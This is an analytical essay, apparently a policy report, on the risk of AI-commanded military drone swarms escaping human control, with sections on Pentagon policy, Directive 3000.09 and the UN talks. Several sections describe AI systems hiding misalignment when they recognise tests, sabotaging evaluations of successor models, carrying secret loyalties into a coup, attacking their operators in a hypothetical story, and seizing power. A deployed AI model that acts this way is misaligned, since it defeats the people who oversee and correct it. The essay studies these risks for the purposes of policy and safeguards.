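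According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court's majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access or change the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises concerns about how far such reasoning could go and asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

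On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The California injunction still blocks the other designation.

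Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The California record describes much narrower limits.

This dispute is in tension with the January memo's instruction to tolerate imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. A model that refuses a lawful order in battle is misaligned from the Pentagon's point of view, and officials considered that danger serious enough to ban a supplier. A model that attacks something nobody meant to attack is also misaligned. The Pentagon could reply that changing suppliers takes less time than perfecting a model. That is a fair answer if the other suppliers' models are more obedient, but an obedient model may still select the wrong target.

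### The case for speed

Competition with rivals is the most familiar reason to hurry. The Decoder reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found that Beijing is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. If China fields capable swarms first, American troops will have to face them whether or not American swarms are ready, and careful testing won't help those troops if it delays the weapons until after the battle.

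Jamming strengthens the case for letting swarms attack without human approval. Suppose a captain must approve every attack by her drones, and the enemy cuts her radio link. The drones cannot attack the enemy's launchers, which fire at dawn. A strict rule that a person must approve each attack then gives the enemy an easy way to disarm her, and only a swarm that can act alone still works.

Delay can also kill people. Cao writes in the foreword to his strategy that the Navy has stopped hundreds of drones and missiles launched by Iran and its allies this year, according to DefenseScoop. Sailors whose defensive software is a year out of date face more danger than necessary. Troops in Iraq ran a similar risk after the Air Force restricted Patriot. Deaths caused by delay are easy to overlook because investigators seldom study them, though they do study deaths caused by faulty weapons.

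Commanders have a strong incentive to reject a swarm that doesn't follow orders, because it may attack their own soldiers. Kane and Chaudhry expect troops to bypass systems they don't trust. Use in the field also reveals faults that tests would miss, which is why Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years".

These are good arguments, though some of them support a narrower rule than the memo's. Jamming is a reason to let a drone finish its attack alone, as Harpy already can, but a much weaker reason to put a language model in command of the whole force. And the Army's commanders wanted Patriot to be reliable, but they believed it already was.

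### When waiting is worth it

A simple inequality makes the disagreement easier to examine. Waiting is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of a serious failure if the military fields the weapon now, and p₁ is the probability after a delay for testing and repairs. L is the loss if the weapon fails, and C is the loss caused by the delay. Both can be measured in lives.

Suppose that six months of work would cut a drone's chance of a fatal failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a failure would kill five people. Waiting saves 0.05 lives on average. If the soldiers whom the drone would have protected lose 0.1 lives on average in the meantime, the army should field it now. The same invented numbers give different answers for a fleet, depending on what a failure sets off:

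| Case | Loss if it fails | Lives saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Field now |
| 1,000 drones with separate faults | 5 each | 50 | 100 | Field now |
| 1,000 drones with a common fault | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | Field now |
| A common fault that starts a wider war | 25,000 | 250 | 100 | Wait |
| The same, but delay may lose a war | 25,000 | 250 | 1,100 | Field now |

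A swarm's size alone doesn't change how the risk of losing control compares with the harm from delay, because using 1,000 drones multiplies both by 1,000. A fault shared by all the drones doesn't change the comparison either, as long as the harm stays proportional to the number that fail. The average loss is the same whether 20 drones in 1,000 fail separately or there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail together.

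Waiting can become the better choice when the harm grows faster than the fleet. One mistaken strike on a lorry leads to an apology, but 1,000 in one night could start a war. With these numbers, the break-even point is a total loss of 10,000 lives, twice the direct deaths, so waiting is clearly better if a war brings the total to 25,000. Separate faults also give some warning, so officers can ground the fleet after the third bad strike, but a fault shared across the fleet may leave them no time to do so.

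But the harm from delay can also grow faster than the fleet. In the last row, fielding the swarm late raises the chance of losing a war by one percentage point, and losing would kill another 100,000 people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths to waiting and reverses the answer again. Whether the inequality favours caution therefore depends on how likely the swarm is to start a war and how likely it is to prevent a defeat, and hardly anyone can estimate either with confidence.

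The calculation also shows a weakness in pushing risk decisions to the lowest level. An officer deciding about one drone will correctly choose to field it now. If 1,000 officers make the same correct choice about drones that run the same software, they field a fleet without anyone having decided whether to field it as a whole.

The army could often take a middle course, such as fielding 100 drones now and holding back the other 900. A fault shared by all the deployed drones would then kill at most 500 people, which may be too few to start a wider war. Delaying those 100 would prevent five deaths but allow ten others. The army would also learn from using them whether the rest were safe to send. Hegseth's call for continuous field experiments fits this approach, but a department that judges its projects by how fast they deploy will be tempted to send all 1,000.

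Delay helps only if someone uses the time. If a swarm's deployment is delayed six months for evaluators the Pentagon hasn't hired, the probability of failure stays the same and the six months are lost. Filling seven vacant posts, however, could make failures less likely without delaying anything.

### Accepted, misjudged or ignored

An armed force accepts a risk when it knows what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad that would be, and goes ahead because the benefit is larger. It misjudges the risk when its estimate is wrong, and ignores the risk when it has a warning but doesn't weigh it.

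The January memo comes closest to acceptance, since Hegseth names a risk and tells his department to tolerate it. But he doesn't define that risk or publish an estimate of it, and he applies the same judgement to office chatbots and the kill chain. The classified annex may be more specific. He has accepted a whole category of risks in advance rather than examining a particular swarm and deciding that it is good enough.

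The documents can't show that he misjudged the risk, because there is no published figure to check and the right answer may differ between weapons. They also don't show that the government ignored the risk, since NSPM-11 made controllability a requirement five months later. The GAO's findings suggest a more ordinary neglect, in which officials agree that safeguards matter but don't staff them.

Timing also counts in the officials' favour. Hegseth wrote his memo before the incidents of 2026, and the Navy announced its strategy on 14 July, six days before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to review their AI policies every year. If officials repeat the January judgement in the 2027 reviews without considering those incidents, it will be much harder to say that the Pentagon has weighed and accepted the risk.

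## The argument that an AI-commanded swarm could escape human control

Whether the Pentagon is right to accept the risk of imperfect alignment depends partly on how a swarm could escape control in the first place. The argument that one could do so has five premises:

1. Competition leads armed forces to hand decisions about a swarm to an AI commander.
2. The AI commander's aims or judgement have a flaw that tests miss.
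3. Secrecy or haste keeps the flaw from people who could have acted on it.
4. The swarm gives the AI commander enough physical force to do great harm.
5. People can't correct or stop it in time.

Some of these premises have much better support than others, and each could turn out to be false.

### Handing over command

In August 2016 Frank Kendall, then in charge of the Pentagon's weapons buying, said that rivals would not be as constrained as the United States, and that it would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't follow them. A year later General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued instead for keeping people in the decision to take lethal action. Slides from NSI (2018), an American research firm, quote both men.

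Kendall and Selva were talking about weapons that attack without a person's approval. Putting an AI in command of a whole force is a larger step, and speed is probably the best reason to take it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes a comparison with chess, where a person and a computer playing as a team could beat either one alone, but not in games with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move. In those games, the person added nothing and could even introduce mistakes. If battles ran at that pace, every decision an army left to its officers would put it at a disadvantage.

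An army could also hand over most of its control gradually, without ever explicitly deciding to give up command. In a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people at first command fleets of drones remotely. AI systems then become so good at handling large groups that almost all control passes to them, and they eventually direct tens of millions of drones at once.

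But militaries value obedience, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, they have an incentive to keep a person in the chain as a fail-safe, because autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops much faster than people could intervene.

This objection makes a deliberate handover less likely, at least in peacetime. It applies less to an army that is losing, which may prefer an unreliable swarm to none. It also assumes that the army can tell whether its swarm is obedient, but American commanders misjudged the Patriot air defense system for years. The competitive pressure would largely disappear if exercises showed that swarms fight about as well under human command as under an AI.

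### Flaws that survive testing

Ordinary programming errors might be enough to cause a disaster. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most never matter, but when eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a software error shut down all their onboard computer systems. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests hadn't revealed what the software would do there.

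AI models can also make mistakes that no person would. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, image classifiers generally recognised objects as well as people did, but they also labelled some patterns resembling static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The software in the captain's drone gave a 91 per cent confidence that it had found a launcher, but such a figure means little if the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

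Flawed aims are harder to find than flawed judgement, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI models are getting better at strategically hiding misalignment and at recognising evaluations. Military tests may be fairly easy to recognise, because a training range has no villagers and the "enemy" follows safety rules. If an AI commander could tell a training range from a war, it might obey every recall order in testing, and evaluators would not learn whether it would obey one in war.

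This premise is much weaker for narrow software. A program that only divides up a search area can contain errors, but engineers needn't worry that it is concealing its aims. The premise would also fail if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

### The rogue drone of 2023

The best-known example of a drone with flawed aims is a story about a simulated test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it in May 2023 at a conference at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, and Willison (2023) preserves the society's original summary. In the story, an AI-enabled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person gave the final go or no-go. Training had taught the drone that destroying the missiles was the preferred result, so it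 treated each no-go as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. In Worldcrunch's version, the drone also cut the communications system.

Many people, including reporters, believed the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society added on 2 June. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, but he still considered the result a "plausible outcome".

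The story is therefore no evidence that a drone has ever turned on its operator, though it does illustrate the danger of rewarding results and giving too little weight to obedience. If the simulation had taken place, it would have exposed the flaw before anyone armed a drone. The argument also needs the far more worrying case of a drone that accepts every no-go in the simulator but ignores one in a war.

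### Warnings that don't arrive

Secrecy and haste make a disaster more likely, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because tests could miss a flaw completely and leave nobody with a warning to suppress. Secrecy matters when, for example, an engineer notices that a drone responds slowly to a recall order, but the news doesn't reach anyone who can ground the fleet. Chernobyl shows that organisations can fail in this way.

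AI may reduce the number of people who could notice a problem. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group could seize power, points out that AI systems could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI agents could also sabotage the evaluation of their successors, so that a developer deploys a misaligned model by mistake, without any official having to conceal anything.

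Even a secret programme can avoid this failure if it lets independent reviewers see its accidents and halt its deployments.

### One fault in a thousand drones

Without weapons, a flawed AI commander can give bad advice but can't attack anyone. Scharre measures the danger that weapons add by their damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He compares several weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one radar. A reusable autonomous drone carrying several missiles might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, so it could repeat a targeting error until it had fired them all.

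Scharre then argues that a military must add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at one time, because a software flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them. Human soldiers give an army a protection against mass failure that identical drones lack, because thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

Some invented numbers show how much difference a common fault makes. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target tonight. The expected number of failures is

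1,000 × 0.001 = 1

whether the faults are independent or shared. Everything else changes:

| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than ten fail | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

If faults are independent, the army will probably lose a drone or two now and then, and its engineers will learn from each case. A fault shared across the swarm makes a mass failure about 100,000 times more likely, even though almost every night passes without any failures.

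A common fault is also harder to find. If an army flew all 1,000 drones for one night, it would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one independent fault. For a common fault, the whole night is a single trial with a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. The army would need about 3,000 such nights, each with a fresh chance of triggering the fault, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it. A simulator can run thousands of nights at little expense, but only under the kinds of conditions its programmers thought of.

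A good objection to the idea that everything would fail together is that armies buy from several companies, whose systems differ. Suppose four companies each supply 250 drones, with separate software and the same 0.1 per cent chance of failure. The chance that at least one company's drones fail rises to about 0.4 per cent, but the chance that all 1,000 fail drops to one in a trillion.

This protection works only if the four fleets share nothing important. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators available to power the cooling pumps. Drones from different companies might run on the same AI model, or take orders from the same orchestrator, which is the aim of the Pentagon's contest. If one fault in ten lies in a shared part, the chance that all 1,000 drones fail rises back to about one in 10,000. Buying from several companies therefore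 protects against faults in the drones' own software, but not against a flaw in the AI commander that directs them all.

### Fuel, repair and ammunition

A swarm that nobody supplies soon runs out of power and warheads. Even in Scharre's own worst case, a failing weapon keeps attacking only until its ammunition runs out.

This objection holds for a swarm that stays at large for months, at least while people still do the refuelling, but it doesn't rule out 1,000 strikes in one night. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) credits Kallenborn with a strong case for counting armed and fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. That label would fit some swarms much better than others, since the captain's force, with its ten warheads, could cause a tragedy but hardly mass destruction.

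Ground crews might also keep a flawed swarm flying because they didn't know about the flaw. If the AI commander reported that it had destroyed ten launchers, the crews would charge the batteries and load new warheads for the following night.

### Too late to stop

A stop button helps the captain only if she has time to use it. Scharre compares this kind of supervision to sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at motorway speed. A driver who isn't paying attention can in theory grab the wheel, but has only an illusion of control.

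Even attentive people may not understand what has gone wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the automatic safety systems and the operators all reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. They made some mistakes in the meantime, though Scharre doesn't blame them, because several of their instruments were misleading.

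*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that a sufficiently advanced AI might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and get around it, but offers little evidence that an AI commander would do this. However, the captain can lose control without the AI deliberately resisting, since under Chin and colleagues' definition enemy jamming alone is enough.

People can usually intervene when a system fails in separate steps. Scharre thinks human operators kept the Patriot missile system's mistakes in Iraq from turning into mass killing of friendly crews, because they regained control after each shootdown. The premise also fails if the swarm has a recall or timer that works without the radio and that the AI commander can't block.

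The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given those before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. Nobody can defend a precise figure for any of them, so the arithmetic mostly shows that a chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely. But one cause can make several steps more likely at once. For example, an army in a hurry is more inclined to hand over decisions, cut tests short and ignore a worried engineer.

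### Wars between smaller powers

War is the most obvious cause of such a hurry. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine wars in which great powers don't fight each other directly, including civil wars and proxy wars. They suggest three ways such wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

A government short of time and soldiers might put a poorly aligned AI system into its military command too early because it fears defeat more than it fears the system. Kempkey and colleagues also give the counterargument that war might make leaders more cautious about unpredictable machines, and that alignment might require little sacrifice in speed or performance.

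Governments may also give AI systems more affordances, meaning information, permissions and powers. A long war can leave a fragile state without enough officials and officers, and AI may take their places. A misaligned system would then have access to secret data and issue orders that nobody has to approve. AI could reduce this risk if it helped the remaining officials instead of replacing them, for example by keeping better records.

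Finally, outsiders may struggle to detect and contain a failure in a war zone. They might not hear about a strange attack, or might be unable to tell whether an AI system or its users had caused it. Even if they could tell, there might be nobody with the access or authority to shut the system down. Some failures would arise only when several sides' systems interacted, even though each system was working properly. Satellite images could make some of this easier to see.

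Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their paper, and they decline to put numbers on it because that would suggest false precision. All three pathways depend on smaller powers obtaining highly capable AI, and they don't forecast when that will happen. The paper is useful as a list of things to investigate, but it adds little evidence that the premises are true.

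### Two swarms that fire on each other

An accident between opposing systems is the disaster that requires the least from AI. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of automated border patrols that start firing on one another by mistake.

Suppose two swarms face each other across a border, and each AI commander has orders to answer any attack within 30 seconds with twice as many strikes. One drone fires by mistake. If both commanders follow their orders, the tenth reply would call for 1,024 strikes, five minutes after the first shot. If the orders were to answer with half as many strikes, the exchange would die out almost at once. The outcome depends on whether the multiplier is above or below one, and neither side is likely to know the other's.

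This exchange would also end when one side ran out of ammunition. If each side had 1,000 single-use drones, that would happen at the tenth reply, after almost 1,700 strikes in total. But both governments would still have their aircraft and missiles, and each would have just suffered hundreds of strikes that no person on the other side had ordered.

Financial markets have already had an accident of this type. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the first official account, summarised by Scharre, one automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted and drove prices down. Later researchers disputed that account, and American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation. Still, according to each of the analyses, automated trading at least made the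 crash worse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the crash to explain a "flash war", in which automated attacks and counter-attacks follow one another too quickly for people to step in. The market recovered soon afterwards, and exchanges now halt trading when a price falls too fast, which happened more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that no one can call a similar halt in a war.

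The comparison with trading probably exaggerates the speed. A trade takes a fraction of a second, whereas a drone has to fly to its target, which could give officers minutes or hours to intervene. But that time doesn't help if their leaders have ruled out intervening. The scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* also includes leaders who show toughness in negotiations by writing stricter defence policies directly into their drones. One border violation then triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious boundary, and so on.

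Faster conventional war could also increase the danger of nuclear war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a country that fears losing quickly may be tempted to escalate to nuclear weapons sooner. It adds that autonomous systems might give leaders more time, and that automation could make military communications harder to disrupt.

A person can sometimes recognise that an alarm makes no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that a machine in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

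An exchange like this could happen with fairly simple software, no hidden aims and very little secrecy, which makes it the most credible way for an AI-commanded swarm to cause a disaster. The argument still relies on analogy, however, because no two such swarms are known to have fought each other.

### A coup with obedient machines

A swarm that obeys perfectly creates a different danger, because somebody might give it an illegal order and it would carry it out. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or arrest a parliament, so even dictators need enough soldiers who will obey. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder. Business Today (2026) reports his warning that a single leader could theoretically control an army of ten million drones.

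Forethought describes several ways to get such an army. A head of state could openly demand its loyalty. In one example, tension with a rival leads officials to buy AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

The head of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into the robots, which would pass their security tests, enter service and later take part in a coup. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Or a few people with exclusive access to a very powerful hacking AI could take over robots that the army already uses.

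Buying from several companies gives less protection against a coup than against an accident. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a quarter of the swarm might be enough too. The military's preference for obedience gives no protection against a coup, because the plotters need the swarm to obey.

The need for fuel and repair is a better defence. A coup has to last for weeks, and somebody must keep charging the batteries and replacing broken rotors. If those people can refuse, the plotters still need human supporters. Forethought expects that robots could eventually replace these workers too, but it is writing about AI that is far more capable than today's and surpasses the best human experts. The objection still holds for current armies, which depend on people for this work.

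Plotters who used the swarm to stage a successful coup might still lose control of it. Forethought notes that if the plotters' AI were secretly misaligned, it might then take power for itself.

### An AI that acts against its operators

The most extreme possibility is that a misaligned AI deliberately seizes power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The very simple model goes from the AI's existence to its attack to the result, and includes little about how the AI would obtain laboratories or factories. The paper notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to focus less on concrete scenarios and risk models.

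*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how such an AI might arise through what it calls a "misalignment cycle". AI agents take over much of a company's AI research. If they are misaligned, they may produce a misaligned successor and sabotage the tests that would reveal the misalignment. The successor, which is more capable, then helps build the next model.

An army could then adopt one of these models as an AI commander. The model might obey on the training range and in its first small battles, so the army would give it more drones and fewer supervisors. It would disobey only once nobody could stop it. Every step is conceivable, but no one has observed the whole sequence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the nearest case, but they seem to have been trying to score well on a test.

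*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes AI safety researchers for mostly describing loss of control in vague terms and arguing from general principles that it could happen. The paper focuses more on military AI agents that attack infrastructure through computer networks.

Those agents don't need drones, and a superintelligent AI might not either. It could use a bioweapon, as in the fictional scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a hostile AI could build an army of robots or take over infrastructure and devices that are already online. This objection seems correct, because if an AI can do these things, keeping it away from military swarms would not make anyone safe.

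An AI commander that couldn't design a virus or break into a power grid could still attack a town with 1,000 armed drones, because the army would have done the difficult work of building, arming and launching them. Handing over a swarm therefore lowers the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes dangerous. The drones would still need people to recharge and reload them, so a weaker AI might cause a massacre but could hardly hold on to power afterwards. To do that, it would have to run its own factories and supply lines or keep deceiving the people who ran them, and an AI capable of that would probably have other weapons.

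## Rules and designs meant to keep people in command

Rules and engineering can do the most to counter the last of the five premises, that people can't correct or stop the swarm in time. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to leave the people who command and operate these weapons "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the older version. The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop". While the 2012 version was in force, CSIS pointed out in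 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

The captain can therefore exercise her judgement before launch, by choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target, and the drones can then attack without asking her. Some flexibility is reasonable, since intercepting missiles leaves much less time for thought than hunting launchers. But a developer could claim that nearly any design allows an "appropriate" level of judgement, so the directive's more specific requirements probably protect people more.

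The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or to break off or ask for new instructions. Its screen must show clearly what it is doing and how to switch its functions off. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Before it is fielded, engineers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive requires "acceptable levels" of risk and explicitly not the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could meet that standard by never attacking.

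Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Many weapons don't need this review. The captain's drones are semi-autonomous and exempt if she must approve every target and they have no other mode. If they also have a mode for attacking without her approval, they need the review even if she never uses that mode. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones, as long as the weapons select equipment rather than people as targets. Patriot would probably be exempt when defending a base, although its automatic mode contributed to the shootdowns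 of two friendly aircraft.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though the Pentagon must then tell Congress. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on design, testing and legal review. It isn't clear how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had been required to go through the review, so either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers.

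### A revision due in September

The president's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The White House wants the new version to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and wants the Pentagon to review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version by late November. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

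That doctrine doesn't settle how much judgement people must exercise. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI enhances, but NDTV reports that it doesn't supply them. The defence bill before Congress would put a requirement for human judgement and some of the directive's testing rules into law, so a defence secretary couldn't drop them by revising the directive. But NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve either.

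### An orchestrator that changes every week

The directive covers only weapon systems. It doesn't mention orchestrators, and one running on a laptop may not count as a weapon by itself. It makes more sense to treat an orchestrator and its drones as one weapon system than to judge them separately. But suppose the orchestrator picks the vehicle under the netting and sends a drone, which flies there and explodes. A contractor could argue that neither is an autonomous weapon, because the orchestrator only selects the target and the drone only strikes it. This argument is weak, since the drone isn't semi-autonomous either unless a person chose its target.

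CSIS wants the revision to settle this by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands munitions. It warns that indefinite caution has downsides too, and it isn't asking for delay. It also suggests covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is too broad, because even a program that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill, and three senior officials can't review every such program.

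Weekly updates are a harder problem. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no numerical threshold. If each update changed a random 1 per cent of the orchestrator's code, about 41 per cent of it would have changed after a year, though no single update would look substantial. The directive's baseline is the approved version rather than last week's, so in principle the changes add up. But somebody has to keep making that comparison, and counting changed lines of code isn't enough, because letting a drone attack at a 60 per cent target match instead of 90 per cent might change only one number.

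The directive also requires testers to check that each update hasn't weakened critical safety features, with automated tools where possible. They must look for new "operating states" and test each one. This works fairly well for a program that can only search, attack or return, but a language model has no such short list of states. Engineers could also replace the model inside an orchestrator without changing much of the surrounding code. A new model would seem to be a substantially different algorithm. To meet Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models, the Pentagon would therefore have to hurry its senior reviews, waive them or decide that the difference wasn't substantial.

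Newer Pentagon rules on software help a little. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, people have had to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers have had to record which AI models they used. Hegseth has loosened safety review for counter-drone systems, however. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The rule doesn't apply to attack swarms. If it did, officials would need evidence of a new risk before they could order another review, even though that review would be the most likely way to find the risk.

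Reviewing the orchestrator's limits separately from its planning might work better. Officials would approve a small program that enforces the boundary, the limit on strikes and the stop command, and they would review any change to it. Engineers could then update the planner every week with ordinary testing. The planner could still choose the wrong vehicle inside the valley, but it couldn't send drones outside it.

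### The talks in Geneva

International rules could apply such limits to several armies at once, but states haven't agreed that any new rules should be binding. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. It doesn't give China's position.

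The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings and that delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

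The compromise gives the government experts two more years, and they will recommend whether the new instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

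No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In October the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, and the ICRC counts 163 states as supporting that call. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, and its disarmament resolutions aren't binding. Support looks broader in the Assembly than in Geneva partly because the Assembly has 193 members and because a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a binding result.

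Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would probably be stricter, because Russia and the United States couldn't weaken it, but it wouldn't bind them unless they joined. The slower talks in Geneva at least include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons might prohibit many swarms, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

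### What an inspector could check

A treaty would also need a way to check that its members comply. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. A burnt-out launcher, for example, doesn't show whether the captain studied the target before the strike.

An army could keep a signed record of every approval. This would show inspectors that somebody had pressed a button, but not that the person had time to think, and the army might have other drones that keep no records. Inspectors could also use a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. If they checked randomly chosen drones and found the fingerprint of the approved version, they would have good evidence that those drones were running it that day. But they would have to trust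 the drones' electronics to report the correct fingerprint, and they would need a new one after each weekly update. Somebody would also have to read the approved software first, which raises the conflict between inspection and security again.

Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. An inspector can count warheads and measure batteries without learning how the drones recognise a launcher, but she can't tell from outside whether the software limits them to four strikes.

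### Area, time and number of attacks

Limits on a swarm can protect the army that builds them in, even if inspectors can't verify them. Suppose the captain restricts her swarm to the valley, to the hours before dawn and to four strikes. If the AI planner misreads "away from the village", or the shared software mistakes farm lorries for launchers, the swarm can make at most four wrong strikes, all inside the valley. These limits reduce the harm from almost any failure because they work even if nobody knows what has gone wrong.

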